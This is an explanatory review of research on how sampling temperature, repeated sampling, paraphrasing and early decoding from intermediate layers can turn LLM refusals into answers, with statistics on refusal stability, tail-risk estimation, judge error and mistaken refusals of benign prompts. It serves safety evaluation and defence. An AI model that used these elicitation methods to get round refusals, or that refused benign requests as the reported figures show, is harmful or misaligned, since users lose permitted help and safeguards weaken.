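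The non-refusals also come from a minority of prompts. At T = 2, about 9% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies to prompts it had refused under greedy decoding were not refusals, including roughly one percentage point of gibberish. If every prompt had the same 8% chance of a coherent non-refusal on each reply, 57% of prompts would produce at least one within ten replies, but only 25% did. Temperature therefore barely affects many refusals, while others are close calls that greedy decoding happens to resolve as refusals.

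A reply that departs from the model's usual refusal opening usually still doesn't answer the request. Howard and colleagues examined 91 harmful JailbreakBench prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused in a standard wording. At T = 2, 43% of the sampled replies departed from the greedy wording within four tokens, but the model still kept about 93% of its refusals on that benchmark. Work on shallow alignment found that early tokens shape the rest of a reply, but this tuned model seems to favour many refusal openings rather than one. The two-token example makes refusals look more fragile than they are because it allows only one way to refuse.

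### A non-refusal is not a harmful answer

Some of the prompts behind Gemma-4-E4B's 38.2% rate were benign, and the count also includes harmless replies to harmful prompts. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often the model gave harmful answers to harmful requests.

Howard and colleagues also scored the replies against the benchmarks' own labels, which shows how many refusals were mistakes. Of the 1,313 prompts that Gemma-4-E2B refused under greedy decoding, 228 (17%) were benign. For the other models, the benign share was between 8% and 14%. Losing the refusal is an improvement when the prompt is benign. Gemma-4-E4B answered 71.0% of JailbreakBench's benign prompts under greedy decoding and 76.6% at T = 2.

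Qwen2.5-7B refused 1,019 of the harmful prompts under greedy decoding. When ten replies were sampled for each of these prompts, 4.3% of all the replies were coherent non-refusals at T = 1 and 6.2% at T = 2.

Non-refusals and harmful replies were both counted for one unusual group of 31 prompts, on which a model's greedy reply had begun as if to comply and then declined. At T = 2, the judges marked 104 of 310 replies as coherent non-refusals and 31 as harmful, so at least 70% of the non-refusals were not harmful. The group is too small and unusual to give a ratio for refusals in general, but it shows that the two counts can differ widely.

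Every reply also stopped at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words. That is enough to show whether a model is refusing, but often too little to show whether it would have answered completely and accurately. The results are good evidence that the models can start other kinds of reply to refused prompts, but much weaker evidence that they can still produce the refused content.

Refusals are harder to judge at high temperature because their wording changes. Qwen2.5-7B's replies to the 1,019 harmful prompts began with a recognized refusal phrase 72.5% of the time at T = 1 and 47.3% at T = 2. The panel counted 95.6% of the replies as refusals at T = 1 and 92.5% at T = 2. Counting only replies that began with a recognized phrase would therefore have shown refusals falling by about 25 points instead of about three.

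The panel seems reasonably accurate. Three of the researchers labelled 50 replies by hand, and their majority label matched the panel's on 45. The panel labelled the other five as refusals, but most of the researchers did not. The researchers agreed with all 25 of the panel's non-refusals, so the panel may slightly undercount non-refusals, although a sample of 50 is too small to be sure.

### Refusal-gated decoding

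Refusal-gated decoding keeps a model's greedy refusals at high temperature without changing how it samples replies to other prompts. The obvious way to do this is to generate a complete greedy reply, check whether it is a refusal, and sample a new reply only if it isn't. That nearly doubles the waiting time. Howard and colleagues save most of that time by checking only the opening, since refusals tend to start in predictable ways:

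1. The model processes the prompt, and the software stores the results for reuse.
2. The model generates up to three tokens greedily. After each one, the software compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. The text passes if it could still grow into a listed opening or already begins with one. "I" passes, for example, because many refusals begin that way.
3. If the text fails, the software discards it and samples a fresh reply from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
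4. If the text passes all three comparisons, greedy decoding continues. The user receives the greedy reply if it still matches the list when it ends or reaches 128 tokens. If it stops matching earlier, the software discards it and samples as in step 3.

The discarded tokens do not affect the new reply, so for every prompt the gate releases, the user gets a reply drawn from exactly the same distribution as in ordinary sampling.

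The list combines phrases from JailbreakBench, a few that the researchers wrote by hand, and between 2 and 20 more for each model. To find the extra phrases, the researchers collected refusals that the basic list missed. They kept a phrase only if at least 98% of the training replies that began with it were refusals.

At T = 2, the method raised the average share of refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3%. It beat ordinary sampling in 207 of 210 comparisons, one for each combination of model, benchmark and random seed, and tied in the other three. It increased the median response time by 2.2% to 4.3% on prompts that the models did not refuse. A variant that predicts the refusal from a hidden state before the model writes anything reduced the increase to 0.5% or less.

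Most failures involve refusals with unlisted openings, such as a change of subject or an objection to the request's premise. The gate missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals for this reason. Sampling then produced another refusal in about four-fifths of those cases, so the model lost only 4.3% of its refusals overall.

The researchers also tested classifiers that screen prompts and send suspicious ones to greedy decoding. Two of these kept about as many refusals as the gate, but one of them used greedy decoding for 77% of the JailbreakBench prompts that Llama had not refused. The gate kept ordinary sampling for at least 98.1% of the prompts that each model had not refused on each benchmark.

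The gate preserves mistaken refusals along with justified ones, a drawback that response time doesn't reflect. Compared with ordinary sampling at T = 2, it reduced the models' answer rates on benign prompts by 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points. The largest drop was for Gemma-4-E4B on JailbreakBench, from 76.6% to 68.5%. Howard and colleagues chose this behaviour deliberately, arguing that developers should decide in training which requests a model refuses.

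The gate changes which replies a user sees but not the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of an open model can run it without the gate.

### The Safety Stability Index

Larsen examined how likely a second test of a model on the same harmful prompt is to give the same verdict as the first. The study, first released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 876 harmful prompts from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks.

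Each model replied to every prompt under 20 configurations, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Larsen switched off top-p and top-k and allowed up to 512 tokens per reply. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

The Safety Stability Index (SSI) of a prompt is the share of its 20 replies that carry the most common label:

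SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / 20

One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers, so its index is 10/20, or 0.5. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, which means fewer than 16 of the 20 replies share a label. The index measures consistency, not safety, so a model that complied all 20 times would score 1.

A second measure, the flip rate, counts every prompt whose label changed at least once. A prompt with 19 refusals and one partial answer has an index of 0.95 but still counts as a flip.

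| Model | Prompts with any label change | Unstable prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% |

For most prompts that flipped, at least 16 of the 20 replies still had the same label. When only the seed varied, the average flip rate across the four models rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1.

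In a separate analysis of Llama that used a larger Llama model as the judge, a single greedy reply matched the majority label of five greedy replies 98.7% of the time. At T = 1, the figure was 90.3%. A benchmark that samples once per prompt at that temperature would therefore mislabel about one prompt in ten by this standard.

Many flips are only from a refusal to a partial answer, which may be little more than a warning with some general information. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The lower figure is more relevant to whether refused content remains available, because it covers only prompts that drew both full compliance and something less. For 454 of the 3,504 prompt-model pairs (13%), at least one of the 20 replies complied fully.

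### Low compliance, copyright and judge noise

Compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%, so higher temperatures do not seem to simply weaken refusals. Larsen suggests that the models may have written less coherent text at that temperature, which failed to address the request. This is plausible because the experiment used no truncation, so the models could sample even very improbable tokens. None of the judge's three labels covered gibberish, and the judge was unlikely to label it full compliance.

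Instability varied widely by type of request. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 requests about hacking and none of 15 about self-harm. The models complied with copyright requests 45.9% of the time. The category counts are best treated as approximate because they add up to more unstable prompts than the study reports for any single model, but this discrepancy can't explain such a large difference between categories.

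Copyright requests are weak evidence about suppressed dangerous knowledge. A model that sometimes reproduces a passage and sometimes declines may have received unclear training about whether the request is harmful. This instability shows that the model can give both kinds of reply to copyright requests, but not that it can do so for requests that safety tuning clearly teaches it to refuse. The low instability for self-harm requests suggests otherwise.

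Some label changes came from the judge, which sometimes labeled identical replies differently. Greedy decoding should give the same reply every time, but small rounding differences in parallel GPU arithmetic can change which token ranks first. All five greedy replies were identical for 73.4% of the prompts with Llama, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5. Among the prompts with identical replies, the label changed for 1 of 643 with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5.

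Those nine account for 11% of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0, but the judge's inconsistency could have caused many more. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would produce about 51 flips. Its inconsistency on the other prompts is unknown and may be higher, since prompts that always produce the same text may be easier to judge.

The judge's own temperature probably made the problem worse. Claude ran at its default temperature of 1, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Temperature 0 wouldn't have removed the problem entirely. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) used safety-evaluation software from Japan's AI Safety Institute to test the common assumption that temperature 0 makes grading deterministic,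 and found that it doesn't.

Larsen also compared Claude's labels with those of the larger Llama judge for two of the models. Counting only the replies on which both judges agreed reduced the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%, so one erratic judge is unlikely to explain all the flips. The drop doesn't directly measure judge noise, because judges also disagree about borderline replies and two judges can make the same mistake.

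### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Howard and colleagues started with prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding, so any change in behaviour reduces the number of refusals. Larsen included prompts that the model had answered, and sampling can turn those answers into refusals.

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts under greedy decoding and complies with the other 10. At a higher temperature, 3 of the refusals become compliant answers and 5 of the compliant answers become refusals. For the same replies, 96.7% of refusals have survived by the first study's measure and 8% of prompts have flipped by the second's, although compliance has fallen from 10% to 8%.

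In the data from Howard and colleagues, which cover seven models and three benchmarks, the refusal rate on harmful prompts usually fell at T = 2. It fell by almost 10 points for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak. Gemma-4-E2B on XSTest was an exception. It lost 5.5% of its greedy refusals, but the share of harmful prompts it refused rose from 83.5% to about 85% because new refusals of prompts it had previously answered outnumbered the lost ones.

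Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found similar instability. They collected about 322,000 responses from nine models at temperatures from 0 to 1, with weights stored at three levels of numerical precision. At T = 1, the rate of changed decisions reached 53.0% among the more vulnerable models, even when the average success rate of harmful requests changed only modestly. Lower precision generally did little harm to safety, and most of the clear damage occurred in the model that was weakest to begin with.

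The remaining differences are harder to separate. Both main studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B at T = 1. Howard and colleagues found at least one non-refusal in ten replies for 3.2% of the prompts that Llama had refused under greedy decoding and 17.2% of those that Qwen had refused. Larsen found at least one label change in five replies for 23.6% of all prompts with Llama and 22.8% with Qwen.

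Larsen's rates are higher despite fewer replies, probably because partial answers are counted as changes, copyright requests are included and the judge adds noise. The lack of truncation may also matter, especially for Llama, because the other experiment sampled it under the strict p-less rule. Measuring how much each factor contributes would require a new run with the same prompts, judge and truncation.

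The effect of temperature also varies between models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 in models built on Llama and Mistral. Average harmfulness was always higher at 0.7 for the Llama-based models, while the Mistral-based ones showed no discernible difference. The evidence suggests that sampling makes a model's decision on a given prompt less predictable, but the average amount of harmful output may rise, fall or stay much the same.

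### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write intermediate steps before answering, which gives sampling more chances to change the outcome. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented a training method called PreSafe in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*. It teaches a reasoning model to recognize a harmful request and refuse it before writing out its reasoning. They trained two small DeepSeek-R1 models this way, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, and then varied temperature, top-p and top-k.

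The share of harmful prompts that a model failed to refuse generally rose with temperature, top-p and top-k, and temperature had the largest effect. On WildJailbreak, both models failed much more often once the temperature exceeded 0.8. Raising top-p or top-k caused some loss of safety at very high values. This fits the two-token example, in which raising top-p makes no difference until the cut-off exceeds the refusal's probability.

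The sharp rise at 0.8 occurs at a lower temperature than the largest losses Howard and colleagues saw. The prompts may explain the difference, since Chen and colleagues used a difficult subset of WildJailbreak that tests resistance to attack, whereas Howard and colleagues used plain requests from the same source. The sweep covered only models with PreSafe training, so it can't show whether that training makes a model more or less sensitive to sampling.

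Turning off the written reasoning had a far larger effect than any of these settings. Before PreSafe training, the 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 70.9% of the harmful prompts in another benchmark, StrongReject, with reasoning on, but only 3.1% with it off. The judge in this comparison differed from the paper's main judge by around 10%, far too little to explain the gap.

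## Ten thousand answers to the same question

Sampling ten or twenty replies per question reveals only fairly common non-refusals. If a model answers a harmful question once in 5,000 attempts, a sample of 20 replies will miss it more than 99% of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful questions from each of five safety-tuned models, more than 15 million in all. They took the questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, added nothing to make the models more compliant, and sampled at a temperature of 1. A judge model gave each reply one of five scores from 0 to 1, and replies that scored at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

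| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy reply | Questions with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, Olmo gave a harmful reply to one of the 313 questions. When sampled 10,000 times per question, it gave at least one harmful reply to 56 of them.

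### Query-level risk

The last column counts questions, not replies, so a question with one harmful reply in 10,000 counts as much as a question with 5,000. Angell and colleagues therefore also work with the query-level risk of a question c, which is the probability that the judge counts a random reply to it as harmful:

Q(c) = P[h(x, c) = 1]

Here x is a reply sampled from the model, and h(x, c) is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. The chance of at least one harmful reply in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − Q)^n.

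| Query-level risk | Chance of at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% |

The chance of getting at least one harmful reply in 10,000 reaches 50% when the risk per reply is about 1 in 14,000. For Llama-3.1-8B, the result therefore means that roughly three-quarters of the questions exceed that risk. A model could score 74% while giving harmless replies to every question 99.9% of the time.

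If a question gets no harmful replies in 10,000 samples, the chance of a harmful reply could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

### Why the probability is never zero

The softmax gives every token, and therefore every reply, some probability, because e raised to any finite score is positive. Only rounding or a truncation rule such as top-p can reduce that probability to zero.

The softmax gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, even in a network that has learned nothing. If a model picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, it will produce any particular 20-token sentence about once in 10^94 attempts. A refused answer can therefore be possible but too unlikely for anyone to see.

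Preference training with a KL penalty gives a more informative reason. It looks for the model π that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward for reply y, π₀ is the model before this training and β is the strength of the penalty. As described earlier, the best possible result is the starting model reweighted by the reward, π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that maximizing J amounts to minimizing the divergence from this target. Written out in full, the objective is

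J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, so J is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. In the Bayesian reading, the starting model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence and the tuned model is the posterior. Since exp(r/β) is always positive, any reply the starting model could produce keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the same result as a corollary.

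Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-reward replies, so a refused answer with a lower reward would get none. A derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) helps explain why the penalty changes this. The derivative of the penalized objective with respect to π(y) contains the term −β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero. Once a bad answer's probability is low enough, raising it slightly reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the expected reward.

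Take the earlier example of a starting model that answers 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time, so that the odds of the bad answer are 1.5 to 1. If a refusal earns a reward higher by Δ, the odds after training are

1.5 · exp(−Δ/β)

| Reward gap Δ | Chance of the bad answer per reply | Chance of at least one in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 5β | 1% | nearly 100% |
| 10β | 1 in 15,000 | 49% |
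| 15β | 1 in 2.2 million | 0.5% |

With a gap of 10β, the model would refuse in almost any ordinary test, but about half the time, a sample of 10,000 replies would include at least one that isn't a refusal.

Real models can depart from this formula, which doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning on refusals. That stage rewards the model for bringing the probability of a refusal ever closer to 1 and has no term to keep other replies probable. It produced most of the drop in harmful answers in the Olmo model that Latif and colleagues tested. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when β is small and the network can't represent the ideal distribution, training tends to collapse onto a few high-reward replies. Refused answers could then become much rarer than the formula predicts.

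### Why the models differ so much

Angell and colleagues don't explain why the 10,000-sample figures range from 17.9% to 99.5%. Part of the reason may be that a moderate difference in risk can produce a large difference in this measure. A model with a risk of 1 in 3,000 on every question would score 96%, while one with a risk of 1 in 50,000 would score 18%. Under the formula for preference training, that 17-fold difference in risk requires a reward gap only 2.8β larger.

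The models also differ in how their risk is distributed across questions. In a smaller test with 100 replies to each of 100 questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave at least one harmful reply to 17% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B to 11%. With 10,000 replies to each question in the full set, Llama had the higher percentage. Qwen may have a substantial risk on a few questions and Llama a small risk on many, which would explain the reversal. Which model appears safer therefore depends on how many replies the tester draws.

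Olmo, Qwen and the larger Llama all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, yet their figures are 17.9%, 63.9% and 74.0%, so size can't explain the differences among them. Size may explain why the smallest model did worst.

Safety training is a more likely cause. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with up to 1,000 replies per question at T = 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 12% of the questions with one reply per question, 56% with 100 and 71% with 1,000. Two other Llama models with extra safety training reached only 9% and 13% with 1,000. One was the Llama 2 model that Qi and colleagues had trained to recover after a harmful opening. The other had been trained so that its output becomes incoherent when it starts to produce harmful content. The comparison is only suggestive, because these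 two models were older and the test didn't include versions without the extra training.

A low figure could also mean that a model is bad at answering. A model that never learned the relevant facts, or that writes too poorly to satisfy the judge, would produce few harmful replies even if it rarely refused. The counts alone can't distinguish such a model from one that could answer but almost always refuses.

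### Estimating rare answers with fewer samples

Drawing 10,000 replies to every question takes a lot of computation, and the estimates are still imprecise. If ten of the replies are harmful, the estimated risk is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues reduced the computation with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. It draws samples from a different distribution in which the event is common, then corrects for the change.

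Let p(x) be the probability of reply x under the model being tested, and q(x) its probability under a second model that gives harmful replies more often. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the risk unchanged:

Q = sum_x p(x) · h(x) = sum_x q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

The second sum is an average over replies from the second model, so k replies x₁ to x_k drawn from that model give the estimate

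Q̂ = (1/k) · sum_i [p(x_i)/q(x_i)] · h(x_i)

Suppose the tested model gives reply X once in 10,000 attempts and the second model gives it half the time. Each X has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 draws from the second model, X appears about 250 times, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability. The typical error is about 5% of that value. If the researcher drew the 500 replies from the tested model instead, there would be a 95% chance of never seeing X.

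The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals Q, as long as the second model gives some probability to every harmful reply the tested model can produce. It can still be unreliable. If the second model very rarely produces a kind of harmful reply that is relatively common in the tested model, most runs will miss it and come out too low, while an occasional run will come out far too high.

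The ideal second model would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the tested model produces them. Every weight would then equal Q, and a single reply would give the exact answer. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, so Angell and colleagues used a less safe variant of each tested model and adjusted it to be closer to the ideal.

On most questions, 1,000 replies from the variant gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary replies. Across the study's tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000. But the comparison left out questions where none of the 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful. Some of the method's estimates, including one of about 5 in a trillion, are too low for ordinary sampling to check.

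Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had earlier studied the same kind of problem in tiny models of one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. They used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the inputs. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which they measured by running about 4 billion inputs. Using about 65,000 runs, importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolating from the models' internal states, and both methods were more accurate than ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues extended the approach to whole replies from models that people use.

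Because these estimates take less compute, they also made it practical to test different wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 questions, and found that rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. They then drew 100 replies to the riskiest paraphrase of each question in the 100-question subset. The share of questions with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

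Picking the riskiest of 25 paraphrases exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly. Still, a very low risk on one wording is poor evidence that the content is gone, because a model that had lost it shouldn't produce it when someone rephrases the question.

### How much could be judge error?

Importance sampling estimates how often the judge calls a reply harmful, so it reproduces the judge's mistakes. With 10,000 replies per question, even very rare mistakes matter. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, its chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless replies is

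1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 63%

A model that never gave a harmful answer would then seem to give one to 63% of the questions, almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge models make mistakes, but they report no human check of the flagged replies. They used a judge that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had fine-tuned from Gemma 2B, a small Google model, for the benchmark in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Souly and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge scored 0.023 lower than the humans on average, and its mean absolute error was 0.084. It gave an average score of 0.035 to replies that the humans considered completely harmless.

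That is good agreement, but the test was far too small to detect rare errors. Even if all 1,361 replies had been harmless and the judge had flagged none, this would only show that its false-alarm rate was probably below 1 in 450. At that rate, the judge would wrongly flag about 22 of the 10,000 replies to each question in the larger experiment. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless replies with no false alarms.

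Beyer and colleagues checked the judge's positive verdicts. Two people reviewed 400 replies that it had scored at 0.5 or higher. They considered 59% of the flagged greedy replies harmful, compared with 54% of the flagged replies to questions where the judge had flagged only one of many samples. If the 54% rate applied to Llama-3.1-8B and each flagged question had only one flagged reply, its 74.0% would fall to about 40%, still far above the 1.6% under greedy decoding.

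The 54% may be too optimistic for such a large sample, because false alarms make up a larger share of flagged replies when harmful replies are rarer. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in a million attempts and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000. About 10 out of 11 flagged replies would then be false alarms. The 400 replies also differed from those in the larger experiment, since most came from prompts that attack methods had altered and the cutoff was lower.

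*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger human review of 6,642 replies that the same judge had flagged. It found that one flagged reply is weak evidence when an attack works by sampling very many replies, and it recommends collecting several flagged replies per question. If each flagged reply had an independent 54% chance of being harmful, there would be only a 2% chance that five were all false alarms. But the errors may not be independent, because a judge can make the same mistake every time a model repeats a certain kind of harmless reply.

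The results limit how much judge error can explain. If the judge had the same false-alarm rate on every question, that rate would have to be about 1 in 860 to produce the 11% that Llama-3.1-8B scored with 100 replies per question. With 10,000 replies, the judge would then flag practically every question, not 74%. Olmo's result suggests a much lower rate. If false alarms were evenly spread, the rate on Olmo's replies could be at most about 1 in 50,000. If the same rate applied to Llama, it would account for only 18% of the questions.

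The judge's false alarm rate may also vary with the question and with the model that wrote the reply, though. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the accuracy of four other judges varied in both ways. Some of the gap between Olmo and Llama might therefore arise because one model's harmless replies are easier to judge than the other's. The results are most reliable for questions where harmful replies turn up within the first hundred samples, and least reliable for questions with a single flagged reply in 10,000.

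The measured rate of harmful replies also depends on how harm is defined. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight evaluators on the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. The evaluators agreed on 928 of them, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 replies that a human had labelled harmful. One judge used a five-point scale, and its harmful rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3% when only the top score counted as harmful, instead of scores of 3 and above. The StrongREJECT judge wasn't among the eight, but its results may also depend on the cutoff. Beyer and colleagues counted scores of 0.5 and above as harmful and found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful greedy replies to 16% of their questions. This was ten times the rate that Angell and colleagues found with a cutoff of 0.75, but the two studies used different questions, so the cutoff may explain only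 part of the difference.

### A harmful reply may be wrong

A correct verdict of "harmful" doesn't show that the model knows the answer, because a model can write confident instructions that would never work. Wan and colleagues distinguish between doing what a request asks and producing something that could cause harm.

The StrongREJECT judge is stricter than one that only looks for refusals. Souly and colleagues trained it on scores from a larger model, which used the formula

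score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is either 0 or 1, and the other two ratings range from 0 to 1. Vague or incoherent replies therefore score low, but an invented answer can be specific and convincing enough to score high. Correct information is one of the criteria in the fine-tuned judge's instructions, but a model with 2 billion parameters has limited knowledge for checking it.

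Human reviewers don't fully solve this problem. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator could judge whether a piece of code would work but might accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country. The reviewers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* deliberately rated compliance, so a reply could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice.

The choice of questions also limits what the results can show. Souly and colleagues picked questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. Their six categories include hate and disinformation, where a request may call for persuasive writing more than factual knowledge. A harmful reply to such a request shows that the model retains the ability to write that kind of text, but it is weak evidence that the model remembers particular facts.

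### Comparisons that would show retained knowledge

Since every reply has some probability, a non-zero probability can't by itself distinguish suppression from removal. The size of the probability can also mislead. Suppose a harmless question has 20 possible answers, one of them correct, and a model trained to refuse it answers in 40 of 10,000 replies. If 30 of those answers are correct, when guessing would produce about 2, the model has clearly kept the knowledge, even though only 0.3% of its replies give the correct answer.

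A second model that has no knowledge of the answer and never refuses would give the correct answer 5% of the time, about 17 times as often as the first. It would seem more knowledgeable if we looked only at the probability of the correct answer. As in the earlier example of capital cities, the relevant measure is the proportion of correct answers among the replies that aren't refusals.

Comparing that proportion with the base model's would show whether tuning had changed it. If the base model was right in 30 of 40 answers and the tuned model in only 2 of 40, tuning would have damaged either the knowledge or the model's ability to express it. If both were right in 30 of 40, tuning would have made answers rarer without making them less accurate. The formula for preference training predicts that the proportion will stay the same when correct and incorrect answers earn the same reward. If raters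 scored accurate harmful answers lower than inaccurate ones, the proportion would fall even if the model still knew the facts.

The StrongREJECT questions have no fixed list of possible answers, so this test would need experts to check the facts in the flagged replies. The experts would also need to grade replies from a similar model that had never learned the material, without knowing which model wrote each reply. Angell and colleagues had no such control model, so they could not tell whether a few correct details in a reply came from retained knowledge, general knowledge that any similar model would have, or a lucky guess among 10,000 attempts.

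## Reading a model's answer from its earlier layers

Sampling shows what a model can produce, but not what happens inside it before the reply appears. In *Who's asking?* (June 2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues generated replies from the intermediate layers of Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-tuned Meta model with 40 layers. They concluded that when the model refuses, harmful content often remains in the earlier layers and safeguards in later layers hold it back. Their results support a weaker claim, because their method, early decoding, takes only the first token of each reply from an earlier layer.

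### How early decoding works

The model first processes the whole prompt as usual. The researchers then take the hidden state from some layer ℓ at the last prompt token and apply the model's output step to it, as the logit lens does, to get the first token of the reply. The full 40-layer model generates the rest.

Call the hidden state h_ℓ and the unembedding matrix W. Leaving out a normalization step, the distribution of the first token is

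p_ℓ(y₁ | x) = softmax(W · h_ℓ)

and the probability of a whole reply y to prompt x is

P_ℓ(y | x) = p_ℓ(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The formula for ordinary decoding is the same except that the full model's p replaces p_ℓ in the first factor. Dividing one by the other gives

P_ℓ(y | x) / P(y | x) = p_ℓ(y₁ | x) / p(y₁ | x)

Early decoding changes only how often each opening token occurs. Two replies that start with the same token keep the same relative odds, whichever layer supplied the token. Any harmful details in a reply come from the full model, so they aren't evidence of what layer ℓ contained.

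### One layer or any of thirteen

The queries came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests so blatant that the models in the study refused them all. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used another model to reword them less obviously, then set aside 100 for testing. About a tenth of the reworded queries were no longer harmful. A judge model then classified each reply by whether it started to answer or showed willingness to answer.

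| Method | Queries answered, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Normal decoding | 39 |
| Early decoding from the best single layer (layer 25) | 40 |
| Early decoding from any of the odd layers from 15 to 39 | 55 |

The researchers tried 18 layers, and the highest score from any one of them was 40. No single layer beat normal decoding by more than one query in 100. The score rises to 55 only when a query counts as answered if any of 13 layers answered it, so the comparison is between 13 attempts and one.

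If the 55 queries include all 39 that the model normally answers, early decoding turned 16 of the 61 refusals into answers, or about 26%. That is well short of the paper's statement that harmful information can be recovered "most of the time" when the model refuses. A small chance per attempt would be enough to produce it. If each layer had an independent chance q of turning a refusal into an answer, then

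1 − (1 − q)^13 = 16/61

which gives a q of about 2.3%. Neighbouring layers probably give similar results, so the real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows how little each layer needs to contribute.

Howard and colleagues got gains of this size from ordinary sampling by drawing ten high-temperature replies to each refused prompt. They used different models and prompts, so the fair comparison would be 13 ordinary replies to each of the 100 reworded queries, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues don't report.

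They interpret the gap between 40 and 55 as evidence that different layers contain safeguards against different attacks. In support, they calculated how much the outcome for each query varied between layers, using

variance = L · s · (1 − s) / (L − 1)

where L is the number of layers and s is the share of them at which the model answered. This variance was high, but it can't distinguish a specific safeguard from chance. A query that the model answers at a random half of the layers gets the same score as one with a real safeguard in exactly half of them. Better evidence would be a pattern that repeats, such as requests about theft succeeding at the same few layers when someone rewords them.

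### What a different first token can explain

Work on shallow alignment had already found that a tuned model often continues a harmful answer once its reply has a harmful opening. Early decoding is a milder version of the same test, in which an earlier layer supplies one token rather than the five or more a researcher would supply.

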